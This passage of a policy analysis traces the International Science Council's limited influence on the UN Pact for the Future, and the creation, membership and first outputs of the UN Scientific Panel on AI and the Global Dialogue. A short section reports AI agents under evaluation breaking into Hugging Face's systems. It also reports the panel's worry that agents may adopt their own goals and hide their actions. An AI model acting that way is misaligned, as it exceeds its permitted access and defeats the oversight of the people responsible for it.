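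The dates weaken the claim, because the published submission is a revision of 7 February 2024, twelve days after the date on the zero draft, and its title describes it as a submission "to the Zero Draft". Some of the matching phrases may have been in the Council's December version, and others may have come from the co-facilitators' text. Other groups were also invited to contribute, and the engineers had joined the Council in asking for several of the same things. The Council plausibly helped to shape paragraph 92, but the documents do not establish this, and governments later removed some of the parts that most resembled its requests.

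After that, the Council had a fair chance to be heard. The co-facilitators asked for stakeholders' comments by 12 February, the day the Council finished its edits, and scheduled a virtual consultation for 21 February, according to IISD's *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future, Roadmap for Talks* (2024). Poor timing therefore does not do much to explain why so little of the Council's wording survived.

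The claim about the Group of Friends is harder to test, because any influence would have gone through what individual diplomats said in the negotiations. It has some support, since the promise to use more evidence in policymaking stayed in the text through eight months of negotiation while governments cut much of the paragraph around it. Somebody may have defended the promise, and members of a group devoted to science are obvious candidates.

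But the promise was in the draft from the beginning and may not have needed defending. Governments had recently committed themselves to promoting science and technology "including through evidence-based policymaking" in General Assembly resolution 78/160, which the Council had cited in its edits. Also, none of the options in Espey and Casarin's briefing for the group is in Action 42, which deals with the General Assembly. If the group had enough influence to determine the Pact's language on evidence, one would expect some sign of it there. Most likely, the group helped to protect a sentence that few governments opposed.

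After the Summit, the Council quoted that sentence from Action 28 in its article on the Science Missions to show how strongly the Pact supports evidence-based policy. The quotation is fair, but apart from the words "scientific knowledge", the commitment to use evidence was in the zero draft before the Council proposed any edits.

### The AI commitments are a separate matter

Even if both claims were true, they would not extend to the AI panel or the Global Dialogue. The Compact had its own co-facilitators to the end, as the United Nations' *About the Pact* confirms, and the science chapter of the Pact's zero draft had only one sentence about the Compact, which said that it was annexed to the Pact. An edit to paragraph 92 of the Pact could reach paragraph 56 of the Compact only if a delegation proposed it there too.

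The Council does not seem to claim otherwise. Its article after the Summit does not mention the panel or the Dialogue. Its activity report lists subjects on which it briefed diplomats and UN officials, including sea-level rise, plastic pollution and biological weapons, but AI is not on the list. The Council comes closest to a claim in the report's foreword, where Gluckman and Aricò write that partnerships with the UN, the OECD and the European Union let it contribute "valuable insights" on subjects such as technology governance. That statement is too general to connect with any provision of the Compact.

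The panel resembles the Advisory Body's published proposal for regular scientific assessment of AI, down to the six-month interval, more closely than anything the Council wrote. One could still argue that the Council had an indirect influence. Its submission on the Pact had asked for scientists to assess the risks and benefits of AI, which is roughly the panel's purpose. In February the Council asked for "horizon scanning" with scientists, and under the Compact's April draft, the panel was to draw on "horizon-scanning initiatives". But "horizon scanning" is a standard term among people who advise governments on technology, and the Council's requests concerned peace and security and global shocks, while the safety standards in the April draft were explicitly for non-military AI.

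## The AI panel and the Global Dialogue since the Summit, and the Council's part in them

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the terms of reference for the AI panel and the Global Dialogue. They consulted governments on 17 January and 19 February 2025 and other stakeholders on 18 February, according to the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). A zero draft followed, then at least four revisions. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Summit.

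Governments narrowed the panel's role between the zero draft and the adopted mandate. In the zero draft, the panel would have assessed AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and impacts, and looked for biases in AI models and gaps in countries' capacity. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, wanted this passage to be more explicit, according to its clause-by-clause comments on the draft (ICC, 2025). The adopted mandate omits biases in models and limits the panel to synthesizing and analysing existing research, in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". These limits should reassure companies worried that the panel would audit their products or recommend rules for them, although the ICC may have had no influence on the change.

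The third revision, of 24 June, added another limit by stating explicitly that the resolution covers only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The ISC had raised AI under peace and security in its 2023 submission, so part of what it wanted scientists to assess is outside the panel's remit.

The hardest argument was over how much influence governments should have over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, describes it in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The group, which has 134 members, wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and mostly got their way. No government body supervises the panel, but the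 Secretary-General has to give "due consideration" to candidates whom member states nominate. At the adoption, Iraq said on the group's behalf that it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the UN's account of the meeting. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence.

Governments left the AI panel's working methods open because, according to Oweke, they could not agree on them. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides how experts write and approve reports and how they handle conflicts of interest. The AI panel's members have to write such rules themselves.

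### How the panel works

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for the panel's 40 members, who serve "in their personal capacity". The Secretary-General publishes an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints. The selection criteria are expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve.

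Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify who reviews the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member has to step aside.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can set up working groups and consult outside experts "informally". They must produce one summary report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments did not restore the six-monthly reports or the early warnings from the Compact's zero draft. However, they let the panel issue thematic briefs when it sees a need, and these can serve much the same purpose.

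The resolution gives scientific organizations no formal role. Academies, unions and research councils have no seats on the panel, no right to nominate members and no part in reviewing its reports. An organization such as the ISC could encourage good candidates to apply, or suggest experts for the panel's informal consultations. It has a slightly better position in the Global Dialogue, but only because the Dialogue is open to "all relevant stakeholders".

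The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI, help for countries that lack capacity, the compatibility of national approaches, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, in time for the Compact's high-level review. The Assembly may decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

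Neither body has a budget of its own. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to be the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies, partly because these agencies compete for mandates and money. In practice the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies. The panel's *FAQ* says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

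### The open call and the vote on the members

Guterres launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, during the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. In a speech published by the UN, he said that, for the first time, "every country will have a seat at the table of ...". He presented the Dialogue as a complement to work at the OECD, the G7 and regional organizations.

The open call for panel members began the same day and closed on 31 October. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

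The General Assembly appointed all 40 people he recommended, for terms from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The United States asked for a recorded vote. The UN's account of the meeting gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The US position was that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, replied that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. The resolution does not support the charge of regulation, since it allows the panel only to assess research and the Dialogue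 only to discuss. The Americans could still argue that a UN assessment of AI will shape national rules, which is part of its purpose.

Six months earlier, the United States had not asked for a vote on the resolution that created both bodies, although it did ask for one on another text at the same meeting. The panel includes the Americans Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, despite US opposition in February.

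Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, Russia's nominee, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a management position at a state-owned bank. The disclosure rules are meant for cases like this but do not bar such a candidate. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and deal with disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

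Most of the members are academics, and 19 of the 40 are women. Oweke points out that four have their main jobs at large US technology companies, even though governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of the industry. The panel's *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The argument for including them is that companies do much of the leading research, so a panel without them would know less about it. Several members also belong to academies, such as Rita Orji, a fellow of the African Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society of Canada. These are personal distinctions, and no member represents an academy. *Panel Members* does not mention the ISC.

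### The panel's first publications

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The members met in person in Madrid in April and held more than 60 virtual meetings.

The panel had planned to present its first annual report in July, but on 1 July it released a preliminary one, which is understandable after only three months of work. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

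The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. It found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary commitments, but little evidence about which work. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. This lack of expertise is the strongest argument for having such a panel, because those countries otherwise depend on what developers or other governments tell them.

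The panel stayed close to its "non-prescriptive" mandate, except perhaps where it called for more sustained discussion between AI developers, governments and scientists and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option". The UN already had such a platform in the Global Dialogue, to which the panel was about to present its report.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published a detailed criticism, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Dignum had been a member of the Secretary-General's advisory body that proposed the panel. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of members' interests and no account of how the panel chose its topics or settled disagreements. The panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker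 and colleagues also noted that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

The panel answers that its members disclose their interests, serve as individuals and have promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source. Outsiders cannot check whether members are meeting these obligations. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of them, so Tucker and colleagues' request was not unusual. On disagreement, the panel says that its report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point, but this does not show which points were in dispute.

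The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief followed a summer incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of human control over AI, but did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

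An assessment within months of an event comes close to the early warning that governments had removed from the Compact, but it gets less checking. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, according to a UN notice (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count,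 almost every government took part, unlike in the G7, the OECD or the AI safety summits.

The Dialogue does not adopt positions. Its only outcome is the co-chairs' summary, which governments do not negotiate. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that this reduces the summary's political weight. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue had called for a new global system of AI governance, but the calls came from individual speakers.

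The statements also show how far apart governments were. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by the Group of 77 and China, Japan, and Türkiye. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be grounded in international human rights law. Human rights are on the agenda that all governments accepted in 2025, so the countries that left them out may have been setting priorities more than rejecting the subject. The theme with the best prospects was access to AI technology and the capacity to govern it. It came up repeatedly and, according to EJIL: Talk!, could lead to commitments.

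Civil society groups have wanted to tie the Dialogue to existing UN forums so that it does not become another meeting without follow-up. Global Partners Digital describes it as connected to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN's long-running process on digital development, and to the UN's science and technology forums. The resolution partly does this by scheduling the Dialogue alongside other meetings. The first Dialogue took place in the same week as the WSIS Forum and AI for Good, an annual ITU summit. The second will be in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation for the development goals. Meeting in the same city and week makes it easier for people to attend both, but it does not oblige either meeting to act on the other's conclusions, and the Dialogue's only firm connection is to the review of the Compact.

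Access is a related complaint. Global Partners Digital rates the Dialogue only "partly open", because groups outside government face registration rules that may change from session to session. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) sets out several coalitions' recommendations for the second session, including a more inclusive process and a stronger basis in human rights.

### What the Council did after the Summit

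The Council could have spoken at the stakeholder consultation of February 2025, commented on the drafts as the ICC did, urged its members to put forward candidates that autumn, or sent a submission to the Dialogue. It does not appear to have published a response to the consultation, a call for nominations or a statement on the panel, including around October 2026, when Dijkgraaf was due to take over. The chapters on UN work and science diplomacy in its annual report for 2025, when governments negotiated the panel's rules, do not mention any work on the panel either. The Council could still be among the 1,500 contributors to the Dialogue, and individual scientists from its member organizations may well have applied to join the panel.

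In December 2024, after the Summit and a month before the talks on the panel opened, the Council also held a webinar with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. A webinar can prepare scientists to contribute to a negotiation, but it is not a way of submitting a proposal to governments.

The Council's most relevant contribution was supplying experts on AI verification to the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Verification means checking whether claims about an AI system are true, such as a developer's claim to have kept to agreed limits. Any international agreement on AI would need methods for this. But the Board advises the Secretary-General and is separate from the AI panel, which reports publicly to governments.

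Work for the Board can still reach the panel. The preliminary report cites a March 2026 Board brief on deception by AI systems. The Council supplied experts on a different subject, so the citation is evidence of a possible route to the panel but not of the Council's influence.

The Council has also produced guides to AI for science organizations. These suit a federation better than lobbying over the panel would, because its members have to decide for themselves how to use AI and can act on the advice without waiting for the UN. The guides do not contribute to the panel's design or its assessments.

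The second Dialogue may suit the Council better than the first because it will take place alongside a UN forum on science and the development goals. The Council already has a formal channel in that field through the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group.
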